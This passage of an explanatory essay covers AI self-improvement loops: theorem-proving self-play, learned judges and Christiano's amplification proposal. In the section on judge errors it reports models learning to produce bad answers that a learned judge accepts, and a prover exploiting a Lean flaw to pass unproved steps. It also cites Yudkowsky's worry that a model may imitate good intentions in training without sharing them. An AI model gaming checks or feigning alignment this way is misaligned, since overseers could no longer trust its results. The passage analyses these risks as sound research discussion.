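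With γ = 0.05 and k = 0.2, a model that starts at 30 per cent is guaranteed to reach at least 58, 69 and 71 per cent after one, two and three rounds, and further rounds hardly raise the guarantee. A model that starts at 4 per cent has no guarantee, because too few of its answers pass the checker. Four times as many questions would halve k and raise the guarantee's ceiling from 71 to about 84 per cent. The guarantee's large first gain and smaller later ones resemble OptProver's, although a guaranteed minimum doesn't predict the actual result.

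Liu and colleagues then compare training on one difficulty level after another, from easy to hard, with training on an equal mixture of levels in every round. They prove that the easy-to-hard order has a better guarantee if the levels differ moderately in difficulty, there are enough questions and the starting model is good enough. The proof compares two minimum guarantees, so it doesn't by itself establish that this order produces the better model. Their experiments with arithmetic and other mathematical problems agree with the theory.

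A theorem prover still needs a source of harder problems. STP, which Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, trains a second model, the conjecturer, to invent theorems that the prover can only just prove. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model this arrangement by treating all theorems as points in an infinite network. Two theorems are linked if every possible prover succeeds on both at nearly the same rate. The conjecturer takes random steps along the links from theorems the prover knows, and the prover trains on the theorems the conjecturer reaches.

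They prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof relies on assumptions about how well training generalizes, and on the condition that every finite group of theorems has many links to theorems outside it, relative to its size. An endlessly branching tree with three links at each point meets this condition, since a connected group of 100 points has 102 links leading out. A square grid fails it, because a square block of 100 points has only 40 links leading out, and the ratio of links to points shrinks as the block grows. Nobody knows whether real mathematics meets the condition.

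Exponential growth may also have little value, since a prover could learn endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li note that conjecturers in practice tend to produce theorems that are more complicated but not deeper. To avoid this, they propose choosing new theorems whose neighbourhoods in the network overlap as little as possible.

### When the judge makes mistakes

No program can check the quality of essays, advice or research plans, so the loop needs a learned judge. The model trains on the answers the judge accepts. Even if the judge's error rates stay the same, these answers are less reliable on harder tasks, where the model most needs to improve. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 5 per cent of bad ones. If half of the model's answers are good, about 5 per cent of the accepted ones are bad. If only 2 per cent are good, about 73 per cent of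 the accepted ones are bad.

Repeated training makes this worse because the model learns to give whatever kind of bad answer the judge accepts. More search doesn't help, since it finds more such answers. For this reason, the DeepSeek researchers avoided learned judges when training their first reasoning model and used only tasks whose answers they could check by rule.

Even a formal checker can miss an unproved step. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and evaluation programs reject any proof that contains the word. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had learned to use a tactic that, because of a flaw in one version of Lean, could leave a step unproved without triggering this test. Vamshi and Yang checked which axioms each accepted proof relied on. At 128 attempts per problem, they discarded 8 proofs from independent attempts and 19 from tree search, though they don't conclude that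 search caused the difference. If these proofs had been used for training, the model would have learned to use the flaw more often.

A checker can sometimes test a proof idea indirectly. An idea in ordinary language is neither valid nor invalid, but a useful one should make the proof easier to find. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, Simon, Eble and Radons (2026) propose, but have not yet tested, a loop in which a model reads a solution it couldn't have found, extracts several possible ideas and passes each one to a solver that hasn't seen the solution. The model then trains on the idea that leads to the most valid proofs.

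### Amplification and distillation

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested a more general way to do without a checker. He described AlphaGo Zero's search as amplification of its network. Training the network to match the search is usually called distillation. He proposed keeping both steps but replacing tree search with another way of getting better judgements from many quick ones.

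In one version, a person divides a question that is too hard to answer directly, such as whether a long report supports its conclusion, into smaller questions. A model answers these, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer without help, so in the next round the person has a better assistant and can take on harder questions.

Christiano was interested in safety. A program that maximizes a reward needs a reward that captures what people want, and nobody knows how to write one for most tasks. The proposed loop has no reward to maximize. If the first model tries to do what people want, and thinking for longer preserves this aim, every later model should try to do so too. He acknowledged that MCTS wouldn't preserve this aim if a program used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world.

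The proposal relies on a person's answers to the simplest questions, which need no help from the model, and on the person's judgement in dividing questions and combining answers. It has no equivalent, however, of the game results that AlphaGo Zero's value estimates were trained on. The simple answers work like the solved cube in DeepCubeA's training, but a person's way of combining answers lacks the exactness of the cube's rules. If people consistently combine answers wrongly, the model learns the error, and no later result corrects it.

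Small errors can also accumulate. If an answer depends on 100 smaller ones, each correct 99 per cent of the time, all of them are correct only 37 per cent of the time. Christiano suggested reducing such errors by asking each question several times and combining the answers, which works when the errors are independent. The ring attack on KataGo succeeded because its errors were not independent, and copies of one model are likely to share mistakes too.

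Critics also doubt that every hard question divides into easier ones. Understanding a new theory may take months of study that nobody can split into short, separate tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised a different objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Training a model to imitate a person doesn't guarantee that it will share the person's intentions, since it may behave the same way in training for other reasons. Even if every copy of the model is well-intentioned, a large system made of them may not be.

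Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the loop in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) on five kinds of algorithmic problem, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned to solve them from a simple procedure for dividing up questions, without training on the correct answers to the hard ones. The experiment shows that the loop can build on its own answers without breaking down. However, the procedure was exact and a program carried it out, so the experiment did not test whether human judgement would be reliable enough to replace it.
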